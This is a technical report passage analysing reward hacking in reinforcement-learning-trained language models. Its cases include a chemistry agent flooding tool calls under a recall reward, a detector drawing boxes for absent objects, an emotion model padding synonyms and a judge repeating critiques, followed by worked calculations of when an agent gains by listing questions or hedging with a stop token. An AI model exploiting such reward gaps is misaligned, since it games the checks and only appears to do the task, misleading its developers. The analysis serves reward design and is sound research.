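In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer chemistry questions with software tools. One question asks for a compound's identifier in PubChem, a public database of chemicals, and then for its molecular weight. The agent has to call a lookup tool with the compound's name, then pass the returned identifier to a second tool. Every question has a reference chain of two to six correct calls, averaging 3.15. These calls are the target set, so an item here is a tool call.

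To compare rewards, they trained Qwen-2.5-7B for 100 steps with each of four. They left out the supervised fine-tuning that normally came first, because it might have masked a bad habit. One reward was recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made with the right tool and the right arguments (the values it passes to the tool). The other three used F1, so needless calls lowered the score. On 200 test questions, the agents behaved like this:

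| Reward | Calls per question | Calls repeating a tool | Questions never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of tools and arguments | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97% |
| F1 over tool names | 3.13 | 0.6% | 0% |
| F1 over tools and arguments | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0% |
| F1 over tool names, plus an answer score | 3.16 | 3.9% | 0% |

The agent trained on recall called 98.25% of the right tools, but its precision was 19.70%. The agent trained on F1 over tools and arguments had 89.98% recall and 94.33% precision. The recall-trained agent made six times as many calls and gained about eight points of recall. Flooding increased its reward because there was no penalty for the extra calls.

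The recall agent also hardly ever answered the question and kept going until it hit the limit of 16 turns. (It averaged 18.33 calls, presumably because it sometimes made several in one turn, although the prompt asked for exactly one.) The recall reward ignores the final answer, but so do two of the F1 rewards, and the agents trained on those always finished. Under recall, another call might always add a hit, and the agent gives up that chance by answering. F1 gives the agent a reason to stop, because calls outside the reference chain lower the score.

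### Counting calls as a list or as a set

A program that computes precision can treat the calls as a set, which merges repeated calls into one item, or as a list, which counts each repeat separately.

Suppose the reference chain contains the lookup and molecular-weight calls, and the agent makes each call three times. If the output is scored as a set, it has two items, both correct, so F1 is 1. Scoring it as a list gives six items, of which only two match, so precision is 0.33 and F1 is 0.5 (this report's arithmetic). Dariani and colleagues used a list when they scored tools with their arguments, and a set when they scored tool names alone.

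They credit both F1 and the list rule with preventing the exploit, but their results support only F1. The agent with the fewest repeats was trained on F1 over a set of names, so it could repeat tools without penalty. But it gained nothing by repeating them, because a second call to the same tool can't hit a new name. The recall reward also required the arguments to match, so calling a tool again with different arguments gave another chance at a hit. That may be why half of the recall-trained agent's calls went to tools it had already used.

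The list rule may also penalize agents for correcting their own mistakes. Dariani and colleagues describe an agent that misspelled an argument's name, received an error message and made the call again correctly. If the failed call counts as an item, an otherwise perfect chain of three calls has a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86. The agent would still score higher by fixing the error than by giving up, but the failed call lowers its reward just as a spam call would.

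Half of the reward with an answer score depends on how many of the correct values appear in the final answer. Wrong values aren't penalized, so that half is a coverage reward. Dariani and colleagues don't report that the agent padded its answers, but they found this the least stable of the three F1 rewards. They attribute the instability to the requirement that values match exactly. Only 57% of numerical results matched exactly, although 92% were within 1% of the correct value.

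### What training on F1 did to recall

A reward that penalizes needless calls could make an agent too cautious. Dariani and colleagues write that reinforcement learning improved precision "at the expense of recall". They trained three models with F1 over tools and arguments, with and without supervised fine-tuning first. Each cell gives recall, then precision, for the choice of tools:

| Model | Untrained | Reinforcement learning only | Supervised only | Supervised, then reinforcement |
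|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.17 / 85.09 | 89.98 / 94.33 | 93.16 / 93.91 | 95.23 / 96.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.90 / 36.70 | 93.64 / 95.31 | 94.59 / 94.90 | 95.55 / 96.31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.77 / 87.88 | 77.27 / 93.10 | 93.48 / 93.33 | 95.07 / 96.30 |

Reinforcement learning on F1 raised recall in all three models, whether it started from the untrained model or the supervised fine-tuned one. Reinforcement learning alone left recall lower than supervised fine-tuning alone did, but still higher than in the untrained model.

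Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning alone had the weakest result, missing almost a quarter of the right tools. By this report's own estimate (recall divided by precision, times 3.15), it made about 2.6 calls per question, about as many as before training. The F1 reward therefore doesn't seem to have caused the shortage of calls, but 100 steps of training didn't correct it either, while examples of complete chains did. Llama-3.1-8B started out making too many calls, about 7.3 per question by the same estimate. After training it made about 3.1, and its recall rose by nearly nine points.

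Better tool calls didn't always lead to better answers. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B went through reinforcement learning with a reward that didn't score its answers. It then chose tools slightly better, but the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 69.5% to 64%.

### Boxes around objects that weren't there

In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes both images and text, to find objects in pictures. The prompt names several objects, some of which aren't in the picture, and the model replies with one item, a labelled box, for each object it finds.

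The first rewards they tried were standard object-detection scores based on average precision. Average precision is computed for one category at a time, roughly by going through the boxes in order, recording the precision each time a box finds another true object, and averaging these values. The mean over all categories is called mAP. In a variant called AP50, a box counts as correct if it overlaps sufficiently with the true one.

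The official scoring code skips any category that doesn't occur in the picture, even though a reward built on precision should discourage needless boxes. If the prompt asks for a dog and there is no dog, the model can draw any number of dog boxes without losing reward. Shen and colleagues found that models trained on these scores drew boxes for everything in the prompt. The models also drew the same box many times and still received a fairly high reward, probably in part because extra boxes that come after the last correct one don't lower average precision.

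The models' outputs grew much longer during training, especially without the penalty for drifting from the reference copy. This fits the earlier point that when a reward doesn't penalize long lists, only the drift penalty limits their length.

Their remedy, which they call *odLength*, multiplies the score by a factor that depends on the number of boxes:

reward = min(1, true boxes / predicted boxes) × mAP

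If an image contains four objects, this factor leaves the score unchanged for up to four boxes, halves it for eight, and cuts it to a tenth for forty. Learn-to-Ask's format term gives full credit only for a single question, whereas this factor allows as many boxes as there are objects. It also counts boxes that the scoring code ignores, including those for absent objects.

Shen and colleagues trained the same model with each reward and tested it on COCO, a standard collection of photographs, leaving out categories with more than ten boxes. They also used OVDEval, a harder benchmark whose scoring is designed to resist inflated results:

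| Reward in training | COCO mAP | COCO precision | COCO recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.2 | 56.06 | 33.79 | 25.46 |
| AP50 | 11.4 | 45.33 | 31.85 | 21.46 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.02 | 33.34 | 21.68 |
| odLength | 21.1 | 67.34 | 43.84 | 31.01 |

Both plain rewards left the model worse than before training. The flood of boxes didn't even improve recall on the test pictures. It earned reward in training, where the prompts listed only a few categories and boxes for absent ones carried no penalty, but the COCO test covered all 80 categories and penalized every mistake.

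With odLength, recall and precision both rose. The size of the precision gain is uncertain because the paper's tables give 67.34 but one passage gives 57.57, which would be barely above the untrained model. Shen and colleagues also report that the model began to reason about which objects were present before drawing any boxes, which they called the "OD aha moment".

They warn that the penalty can make a model too conservative and reduce its recall. Their results for larger models give some reason for concern. After training with odLength, a 32-billion-parameter model gained about 17 points of precision but only about one point of recall. Still, recall didn't fall at any of the three sizes they tested, and they didn't train the larger models without the penalty, so it isn't clear how much the penalty limited those models' recall.

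### Piles of emotion words

A reward that uses F1 can still allow flooding if it merges different outputs into one item. *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a short video, using any words. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) continues the work with a fuller set of experiments.

People describe the same emotion in different words, so the grader standardizes the words before scoring. It reduces "happier" and "happiness" to "happy", then replaces synonyms such as "joyful" with "happy" too. Finally, it groups the words using emotion wheels, which are charts that place specific emotions under broader ones. The reward is the F1 between the set of groups the model named and the set in the human labels, averaged over five wheels.

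Because synonyms merge, a model that replies "happy, joyful, cheerful" loses no precision if all three words belong to the same group. Lian and colleagues found that the model learned to write long strings of emotion words. They explain that synonyms aren't penalized, while each further word improves the chance of matching the labels. The second point doesn't apply to a perfect synonym, which can't match anything new. But the five wheels group emotions differently, so a word that is redundant on one wheel may add a correct group on another.

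F1 also rewards plausible guesses, although its precision component discourages wild ones. Suppose the labels contain two groups and the model has correctly named one, for an F1 of 0.67. Guessing at the second raises F1 to 1 if the guess is right and lowers it to 0.5 if it is wrong. By this report's own arithmetic, the guess raises F1 on average if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

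The remedy was to multiply the reward by a penalty that depends on the number of words. With n words from the model and m in the labels, every version equals 1 if n is at most m. If n is larger, the three versions are

P₁ = 1/(n − m + 1)

P₂ = m/n

P₃ = log m / log n

P₂ is the same factor as odLength. For a video with three labelled emotions, the penalties work out as follows (this report's own arithmetic):

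| Words from the model | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

P₃ is stricter than P₁ and P₂ for videos whose labels contain only one word, although Lian and colleagues describe P₁ as the strictest and P₃ as the loosest. For these videos log m is zero, so P₃ removes the whole reward as soon as the model writes a second word, while P₁ and P₂ halve it. How much this matters depends on how many videos have a single label.

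Without a penalty, the model scored 68.39 on the test set, compared with 62.52 for Lian and colleagues' earlier model, which they had trained without reinforcement learning. With the penalties, it scored 67.60 (P₁), 67.79 (P₂) and 68.05 (P₃). The February 2026 version of *AffectGPT-R1* lists 67.44 for P₁ and the same figures for the rest. All three penalties stopped the overlong outputs, but P₁ also caused what Lian and colleagues call "reward degradation", so they recommend P₂ and P₃.

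P₂ and P₃ perform about equally well, and P₁ slightly worse. Lian and colleagues trained the model three times with each penalty, and the average scores were 67.74 for P₁, 68.05 for P₂ and 68.00 for P₃, with standard deviations of 0.15, 0.33 and 0.10. The penalties seem to lower the score by less than a point, but this is the same score that the model had learned to exploit, and it doesn't reward brevity. The researchers also record only whether an output was overlong, so their results don't show how many words the model wrote with or without a penalty.

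The penalties may not have fully removed the habit. On benchmarks where the model only has to classify a person's feelings as positive or negative, the trained model scored slightly lower than its predecessor (79.39 against 81.30 on one of them). Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to the model still listing fine shades of emotion where one simple word would do. This model was apparently trained with a length penalty, since its score on the main test matches that of the model trained with P₃.

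### Critiques that multiplied, then repeated themselves

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trains a model to judge replies. The judge reads two replies to the same prompt, writes a critique of them and picks the better one. Because there are only two choices, it often picks correctly for bad reasons. In one test, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. The Alibaba team therefore rewarded the judge for making the same points as a human critic, as well as for picking the right reply.

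The team first measured the overlap by recall, and the judge learned to make too many points. Its training reward rose, but its benchmark results got worse.

Recall had looked like a good choice beforehand. The team had tested several ways of scoring critiques on 49 that they had labelled by hand. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader and every human point counted, recall agreed with the labels on 94% of the critiques, against 86% for F1 and 80% for precision. But the judge that wrote those critiques hadn't trained on any of these scores, so the test didn't show how easy each score would be to exploit once a model trained on it.

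After the team switched to F1, a different problem appeared late in long training runs. The judge learned to repeat the same critique many times, so its responses became extremely long. Its reward for critiques rose implausibly, while it picked the right reply less often.

It isn't obvious why repetition would raise the reward. Under the published instructions, the grader, a language model, is supposed to count only distinct points, so repeats shouldn't affect the reward. The grader may have miscounted them. The team also used a second model to predict the reward for examples that had no human critique, and repetition may have raised that model's predictions instead. The team doesn't report a test that would distinguish between the two explanations.

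They responded by adding a check to the grader's instructions. If the critique makes the same point several times, the grader now gives it zero for precision, recall and F1 without examining anything else. This is much harsher than the list rule in the chemistry study, where a repeat only lowers precision.

The reward's use of F1 also leaves some room for padding. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1, plus a fixed bonus if F1 is above 0.5. If the human critic made three points and the judge makes all of them, the judge can add up to five needless points and still earn the full bonus, because F1 only drops to 0.5 when the critique reaches nine points (this report's own arithmetic). Below nine points, the extra points don't lower the reward, just as they wouldn't under an any-hit reward.

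*Eat Your Precision* (2026) applies the same diagnosis to rewards that grade free-form answers against a checklist. It treats the usual score as recall and adds a precision term.

### Search agents and lists of possible answers

Agents that search for information before answering a question can face the same incentive. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A2Search*, worked with questions that have more than one valid answer. Their reward is 0 if the output has the wrong format and 0.1 if none of its answers is valid. If at least one is valid, the reward is

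1 − α(1 − F1)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0, this is an any-hit reward for correctly formatted outputs, and at α = 1 it is simply F1. The single number α therefore controls how much precision matters.

Suppose there is one valid answer, and a list of ten is certain to include it. By this report's own arithmetic, the list earns 0.84 at α = 0.2, so a single answer is the better choice only if it is right more than 82% of the time. At α = 0.8, the list earns 0.35 and that threshold falls to 27%. Raising α therefore gradually weakens the incentive to list answers.

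*MaskSearch* (2025) first rewarded the model for the share of the correct answer's tokens that appeared in its output, and the model padded its answers with irrelevant information. A penalty on length, rather than on the number of answers, made the output much shorter, but the model still listed possibilities in the space it had left, where short candidates such as names or dates fit easily.

The reward that worked best in *MaskSearch* came from a language model that judged whether the answer was correct. It beat the other two rewards by 34.71 and 19.48 on the final test. A model also judged that test, which may have favoured this reward, but the gaps are large.

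### How the cases compare

The four main cases differ in what the model could multiply and in how well the evidence supports the remedy:

| Model | One item | Extra items that were free | Test of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry agent | A tool call | All of them | Same model under each reward, with calls counted |
| Object detector | A labelled box | Boxes for absent objects and some duplicates | Same model under each reward, with output length and test scores |
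| Emotion recognizer | An emotion word | Synonyms | Same model with and without penalties, but no word counts |
| Critique writer | A point of criticism | All under recall, repeats under F1 | Described in words, without figures |

Only the chemistry agent and the critique writer were rewarded purely for recall at any stage of training. The object detector and the emotion recognizer trained on scores that included precision, but they still flooded the grader because the scoring program didn't count some of their output, and a precision term discourages flooding only with items that are counted.

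Models don't always flood the grader when extra items carry no penalty. The chemistry agent trained on a set of tool names could have repeated its calls without penalty but almost never did. In most of the other cases, the extra items also had some chance of adding a hit. Repeated critiques are the main exception.

The chemistry study and the object detector provide the strongest evidence that the reward caused the behaviour, because in both, the reward changed while the starting model stayed the same. In the chemistry study, the switch from recall to F1 over tools and arguments also replaced a set with a list, so more than one thing changed, but the F1 reward that kept the set worked just as well.

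These results all come from fairly small models, each trained for a narrow task. The chemistry comparison used a model with 7 billion parameters, and the object detector had 3 billion. Researchers are also more likely to write about reward hacking when they run into it, so these cases can't show how often a coverage reward leads to flooding. In addition, nobody had to respond to the extra items, the way a pharmacy customer would.

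## What a penalty on the number of questions does to the incentive

Learn-to-Ask's format term is a bonus of up to 1. The first question in a message doesn't reduce it, and the second and third each reduce it by 0.5. Later questions carry no further penalty because the bonus is already zero.

Whether these penalties deter an agent from asking a list of questions depends on how much reward a hit earns and how much extra questions raise the chance of one. The calculations below are this report's own unless a source is named.

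### How much a hit is worth

A direct hit adds β to the reward. AgentScope's sample code sets β to 2, and we can check that value against the averages that Wei and colleagues published. The average total reward is the average decision score, plus the average format score, plus β times the average content score on correct decisions. For the untrained 7B model, subtracting the decision and format scores from the total leaves 2.174 − 0.751 − 0.629 = 0.794 for the β term.

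The published content average covers only the turns on which the agent rightly continued, so the average over all turns has to be reconstructed. The accuracies imply that about 72.7% of turns called for another question. The untrained model continued on 97.5% of those, with an average content score of 0.501, which contributes 0.727 × 0.975 × 0.501 = 0.355. It stopped on 15.5% of the remaining turns, which adds 0.273 × 0.155 = 0.042 if a correct stop gets a content score of 1. The overall content average is then 0.397, and 0.794 / 0.397 = 2.00.

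The ModelScope tutorial, like AgentScope's code, gives a correct stop a content score of 1, and the published averages support that value. Wei and colleagues report averages to three decimals for six models (two untrained models and two trained versions of each). With a stop score of 1, all six imply a β between 1.998 and 2.002. If a correct stop scored 0 instead, the figures for the untrained 7B model would imply a β of 2.24 and those for the trained one 3.11, although both were scored with the same formula. Solving those two rows for both unknowns, without assuming a stop score, gives a β of 2.00 and a stop score of 1.00.

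A hit is therefore worth 2, or four times the price of a second question.

### When only a direct hit counts

The simplest case leaves out the half credit for relevant questions, so the content score is either 1 or 0. Suppose each question hits independently with probability p. The expected reward is then 2 + 2p for one question, 1.5 + 2(1 − (1 − p)²) for two, and 1 + 2(1 − (1 − p)^k) for a list of k questions, where k is three or more.

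The second question adds 2p(1 − p) in expected content. This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, the same as the penalty for asking it. So a second question at best leaves the expected reward unchanged. This result is sensitive to β. At β = 3, a second question would raise the expected reward for any p between 0.21 and 0.79.

Asking three or more questions forfeits the whole bonus of 1. Going from one question to three adds at most 0.77 in content, and going to four adds at most 0.94, so neither makes up for the lost bonus. Going to five can add as much as 1.07, which is enough to make up for it. Five questions earn more than one when p is between 0.23 and 0.45, and ten earn more than one when p is between 0.08 and 0.50. When p is above 0.5, a single question earns more than 3, which is the most that three or more questions can earn.

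At p = 0.13, the untrained models' hit rate, the expected rewards are:

| Questions | Chance of a hit | Format bonus | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 1 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.34 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0 | 2.88 |

The reward falls until the third question, then rises with each further question, and at the eighth it exceeds the reward for asking only one. The penalty therefore still leaves an incentive to ask many questions, since an agent that would otherwise ask three earns more by asking twenty.

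The initial drop in reward as questions are added gives some protection in training. A model that usually asks one question and occasionally adds a second or third will tend to stop adding them, because they lower its reward. To earn more than it does with one question, it would have to write eight at once, which a model prompted for exactly one presumably does very rarely. A model that started out writing long lists would lack this protection. From the third question on, each addition raises the reward, so small changes would lead the model further from asking a single question.

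These results assume that the questions hit or miss independently. In general, a list of three or more questions earns more than a single question only if it raises the chance of a hit by more than 50 percentage points, and a pair only if it raises the chance by more than 25. Suppose exactly one fact is missing and the agent gives fever and phlegm a 40% chance each. Asking about both raises the chance of a hit from 0.4 to 0.8, so the second question increases the expected reward. At p = 0.13, five questions that never overlap hit with probability 0.65 and earn 2.30, slightly more than the single question. Overlapping questions, or patients for whom the model always misses, shift the break-even point against longer lists.

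### Half credit for relevant questions

The actual content score also gives 0.5 to a question that is relevant but doesn't hit. If a single question has an expected content score of c, it earns 2 + 2c on average, while a list that is certain to hit earns 3. The list therefore earns more only when c is below 0.5.

The untrained models average 0.501 and 0.503. On average, then, the penalty is just sufficient, with almost nothing to spare. (The average includes messages that broke the one-question rule, so the figure for true single questions could be slightly lower.)

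A relevant miss scores halfway between a hit and an irrelevant question, so c is below the 0.5 threshold exactly when a question is more likely to be irrelevant than to hit. The untrained 7B model's averages imply that about 13% of its messages were hits, 74% were relevant misses and 13% were irrelevant, which puts its c at about 0.5.

The half credit makes lists much less attractive because most single questions now earn half the content score anyway, so a list has less to gain. At the rates above, eight independent questions have an expected reward of 2.67, compared with 3.00 for one. Without the half credit, eight questions had the higher expected reward.

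ModelScope's tutorial removes most of this protection because it has no 0.5 level, only the 0.1 for generic questions. The tutorial doesn't specify how it combines the format and content scores. If it used Wei and colleagues' formula, and every relevant miss got 0.1, then at the untrained rates one question would earn 2.41 and nine would earn 2.49.

### Why the average is the wrong test

GRPO compares messages written for the same prompt, so the incentive depends on the content score on each turn. Single questions that average 0.50 will normally score lower on some turns, and on those turns a list of questions that includes a hit scores above average.

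On a hard turn, four single questions might get content scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, while a list of ten questions gets 1. With the format term included, the rewards are 3, 3, 2 and 2 for the single questions and 3 for the list, which gives the list an advantage of +0.82. Without the format term, its advantage would be +1.60, so the penalty roughly halves the incentive to produce the list but doesn't reverse it. On an easier turn, where the single questions score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the same list gets an advantage of −0.82.

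Training makes hard turns rarer. The trained 7B model's average content score was 0.665, so its single questions earned about 3.33 on turns where it was right to continue, well above what any list of three or more could earn. The model would most likely learn to ask lists of questions early in training, if at all, or on complaints it never learned to handle.

### Closing the gap

Subtracting another 0.5 for every question after the third would ensure that no extra question raises the expected reward, assuming independent questions and no half credit. But a list of ten questions that included a hit would then earn 1 + 2 + 1 − 4.5 = −0.5, less than the 0 the agent gets for wrongly ending the conversation. Wei and colleagues want the decision to continue or stop to take priority over the quality of the question. Their penalty levels off, which preserves that priority because a correct decision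 always earns at least 1.

Doubling the format scores, to 2, 1 and 0, would close the gap and keep the order. A single question would earn at least 3 even if it were irrelevant, and a list of three or more could earn at most 3. Adding a second question would reduce the reward by 1, which is enough to deter it even when the two questions don't overlap. Halving β to 1 would have the same effect on lists, but would also give good questions less weight relative to the decision score.

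A larger format bonus also reduces the influence of differences in content while some messages in a group contain lists, because differences in format then dominate the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. This effect should fade as the lists disappear. When every message in a group has one question, they all get the same bonus, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average.

### A constant price per question

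The penalty could also be the same for every question, including the first, but its size is hard to set. If there is no half credit and a hit is worth 2, the first question at p = 0.13 adds 0.26 to the expected reward and the second adds 0.226. The penalty has to be above 0.226 to deter the second question and below 0.26 to leave the first worth asking.

In general, one question is the best choice only if the penalty per question is between 2p(1 − p) and 2p. This range is only 2p² wide, and it shifts with p. A penalty of 0.24 works at p = 0.13, but under that penalty the best message has three questions at p = 0.30 and none at p = 0.05. Since p varies from turn to turn, no single penalty works for every turn. With half credit, the first question earns 1 on average, which widens the range at the untrained rates to between 0.23 and 1.00, but the lower limit still changes with p.

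If the penalty is too high, the agent does best by continuing without asking a question, for instance by thanking the customer for the information, and it would still collect the decision score. Wei and colleagues' format term discourages this, because a message without a question gets no bonus. Their published grader prompt is less clear, because it lists scores for one question, two questions, and three or more, but none for zero.

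Exempting the first question from the penalty removes the upper limit on the penalty's size, because even a large penalty on the second question does not discourage the first. Every turn on which the agent should continue calls for a question, so there is no reason to penalize the first one. The penalty on the second question only has to exceed the most that question could add, which is 0.5 when the questions are independent and 1 when they don't overlap.

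### Discounting a hit by the size of the list

Classification researchers have worked on the closely related problem of how much to penalize longer lists of answers. For example, a classifier that is uncertain which disease a patient has can list several candidates. In *Learning Nondeterministic Classifiers*, del Coz, Díez and Bahamonde (2009) argued that the prediction should include the true class and as few others as possible, and they scored it with measures borrowed from information retrieval.

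Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, put this and later proposals into one framework. A set of s classes earns nothing if it misses the true class and g(s) if it contains it, where g is a discount that falls as the set grows. The expected score is then

g(s) × (probability that the set contains the true class)

For any given size, the best set consists of the s most probable classes. Finding the best size only requires comparing one set of each size. Adding the next class pays if

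p_next / P > g(s) / g(s + 1) − 1

where P is the combined probability of the classes already in the set. The more likely the set already is to be right, the more probable the next class has to be.

Mortier and colleagues also show that the search can stop at the first drop in the expected score if 1/g rises by at least as much at each step as it did at the previous one. A discount that falls and then levels off breaks this condition, and the score can drop and later recover, as it does under Learn-to-Ask's penalties.

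The pharmacy fits this framework when exactly one fact is missing. Suppose the agent assigns five facts probabilities of 0.34, 0.24, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.05. The table compares three discounts from the literature, labeled by the reward each gives for a pair that contains the right answer. The discounts g(s) are 1/s, 1.6/s − 0.6/s² and 2.2/s − 1.2/s².

| Questions | Chance of a hit | Pair worth 0.50 | Pair worth 0.65 | Pair worth 0.80 |
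|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The best number of questions is one under the first discount, two under the second and three under the third. Under Learn-to-Ask's penalties, without half credit, the five messages score 2.68, 2.66, 2.60, 2.90 and 3.00, so asking everything scores highest.

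Classifiers with a reject option show a similar all-or-nothing pattern, since they either name one class or decline to answer. Mortier and colleagues treat declining as predicting the full set of classes, for a fixed reduced reward. Learn-to-Ask's penalty creates a similar choice with a threshold of 50%. When the agent's confidence in its single best question is below that level, a list that is certain to hit earns more reward. However, a classifier that declines leaves the user with no answer, while an agent that picks the full set sends the customer a very long message.

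### What a discount assumes about the user

Under the 1/s discount, a pair that contains the right answer is worth half as much as the right answer alone. A user would get the same value on average by picking one of the two at random, so narrowing the possibilities to two has no value in itself. Mortier and colleagues prove that a single class is then always among the best predictions, and that under any steeper discount only a single class is best. They consider such discounts "practically pointless" because they want a classifier to admit uncertainty. They require the discount to be milder than 1/s, following an argument they trace to Zaffalon and colleagues (2012). A milder discount suits a user who prefers a list that contains the answer to the risk of a single guess.

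The property they reject is useful for an agent that should ask one question at a time. The chance that k questions produce a hit can't exceed k times the chance for the best single question, regardless of how the questions overlap or how many facts are missing. A list could therefore never beat the best single question if the reward divided the content score by the number of questions. This also holds with half credit, as long as the grader scores a list by its best question. The agent would still earn at least 1 for a correct decision. The drawback is that two questions that both hit would earn half the content score of a single question that hits.

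A milder discount suits other users, such as a doctor who can use a list of three candidate diagnoses to rule out the rest and may value it nearly as much as a single answer. *Reliable Part-of-Speech Tagging of Historical Corpora through Set-Valued Prediction* (2020) applies the framework to words in old texts whose grammatical category is uncertain, with an adjustable parameter for how quickly a list loses value as it gets longer. Conformal prediction, which the survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts with this approach, returns a set that contains the truth with a chosen high probability. At 90%, the agent in the example would need four questions. This method suits a user who cares more about not missing the truth than about keeping the list short.

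These discounts also don't account for the time a customer spends answering questions. A doctor with three candidate diagnoses still has to find out which is right, whereas a customer who answers three questions has settled all three and lost only time. The customer loses that time whether or not any question hits, but a discount on hits deducts nothing when they all miss. A fixed penalty for each extra question reflects the lost time more closely. Learn-to-Ask deducts a quarter of the value of a hit for each of the second and third questions, but adds no further penalty from the fourth question onwards.

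## Stop tokens, and when the format reward is paid

A questioning agent that is uncertain which fact is missing can hedge by asking about several at once. If it is uncertain whether anything is missing, it can hedge by asking a question and ending the conversation in the same message, such as "Do you have a fever?" followed by the stop token.

The training program has to read this message as either continuing or stopping before it can award the decision score, and its reading determines whether the hedge pays. The table shows what the message earns with β = 2 and full content credit for a correct stop, if the question hits whenever a fact is missing. (The calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.)

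| How the program reads the message | Reward if a fact is missing | Reward if nothing is missing |
|---|---|---|
| As a stop, because it contains the stop token | 0 | 3 |
| As a question, because it contains more than the stop token | 4 | 0 |
| As whichever is correct on that turn | 4 | 3 |

The stop token alone would earn 0 when something is missing and 4 when nothing is, and the reverse is true of the question alone. A program that always reads the combined message the same way therefore gives the agent no reason to send both. A lenient program rewards sending both, and a programmer could write one by accident, by checking for a question on turns that call for one and for the stop token on all other turns. If the agent thinks the two cases are equally likely and its questions have an expected content score of 0.5, sending both earns 3 on average, while stopping earns 2 and asking earns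 1.5.

In Learn-to-Ask, a stop earns the one-point format bonus only if the output is the stop token and nothing else. If the decision were scored leniently, losing that point would deter an agent from hedging with extra text only if it were more than 75% sure that nothing was missing. The requirement removes the incentive to hedge completely if it also applies to the decision score, so that anything other than the bare stop token counts as continuing.

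A language model acting as grader could also be lenient. In ModelScope's tutorial, the grader gives full format credit for asking exactly one question "or" for correctly outputting the stop token when no question is needed, and the content rule has the same structure. A response that asks a question and then outputs the stop token arguably satisfies one half of each rule on every turn. The tutorial's reward function also receives the correct decision, so a strict text comparison there would catch this hedge.

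All of this is inferred from the rules. Wei and colleagues don't report an agent that hedged in this way.

If a model did find such a gap, GRPO could quickly train it to exploit the gap more often. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), models trained for 20 rounds against a checker that accepted some wrong answers. The checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repeats showed the same pattern. But 39% of these models' answers were already wrong and accepted at the start of training. A pharmacy assistant prompted to write either one question or the stop token would presumably combine the two much less often at the start.

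### When stopping pays

If the program reads messages strictly, the agent has to choose between sending the stop token and asking a question. Let s be the agent's probability that nothing is missing, and let c be the expected content score of a single question when something is missing.

A correct stop earns 1 for the decision, 2 for content and 1 for format, so stopping earns 4s on average. Asking earns nothing if the agent should have stopped and 2 + 2c otherwise, which averages (1 − s)(2 + 2c). Stopping is the better choice when

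s > (1 + c)/(3 + c)

Without the format term, stopping earns 3s and asking earns (1 − s)(1 + 2c), and the threshold becomes (1 + 2c)/(4 + 2c).

| Expected content score c | Threshold with the format term | Threshold without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 (untrained model) | 3/7, or 0.43 | 2/5, or 0.40 |
| 0.665 (trained 7B model) | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both thresholds are below one half because a correct stop always gets the full content score, while a question usually doesn't. The format term adds the same point to a correct stop and a well-formed question, so the difference in content score becomes smaller relative to the total reward and the threshold moves closer to one half.

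At a threshold of 3/7, an agent that is only just willing to stop would be stopping too early four times out of seven. Under this reward, a needless question is a worse mistake than a premature stop, because it forfeits the 4 points for a correct stop, while a premature stop forfeits only the 3 points that a question would have earned on average. In a pharmacy, a premature stop seems worse, because a missing fact could lead to the wrong medicine, while a needless question takes the customer only a few seconds to answer.

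An agent that asks a needless question can still stop on the next turn, but it also can't correct a premature stop, because stopping ends the questioning. Yang and colleagues point out that a language model, unlike most agents in classic reinforcement learning, determines the length of its own episodes. But in Learn-to-Ask each training episode is a single message, so an agent that stops early loses only that turn's reward, no matter how many facts were still missing.

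Designers could raise the threshold by reducing the reward for a correct stop. If its content score were 0.5 instead of 1, the threshold would be one half when c = 0.5. If they considered a premature stop three times as bad as a needless question, the threshold should be 3/4, and a correct stop would have to earn a total of 1 point instead of 4.

### How GRPO changes the threshold

These thresholds come from the expected reward, but GRPO removes most of the imbalance when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four messages in a group of five ask a question and one stops. If nothing is missing, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the stop gets an advantage of +2. If something is missing and every question gets 3, the rewards are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0, and the stop gets an advantage of −2. The two advantages are equal in size, so training favours stopping only when s is above one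 half.

Rewards vary between questions, which lowers the threshold slightly, to about 0.49 for a group like this one at the untrained 7B model's rates of hits and misses. *GDPO* (2026) criticizes GRPO for losing distinctions between different combinations of rewards, and proposes normalizing each reward separately before adding them. Losing those distinctions helps here, because it offsets a reward that makes stopping too attractive. A version of GRPO that skips the division would keep the lower threshold.

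### What the reported accuracies show

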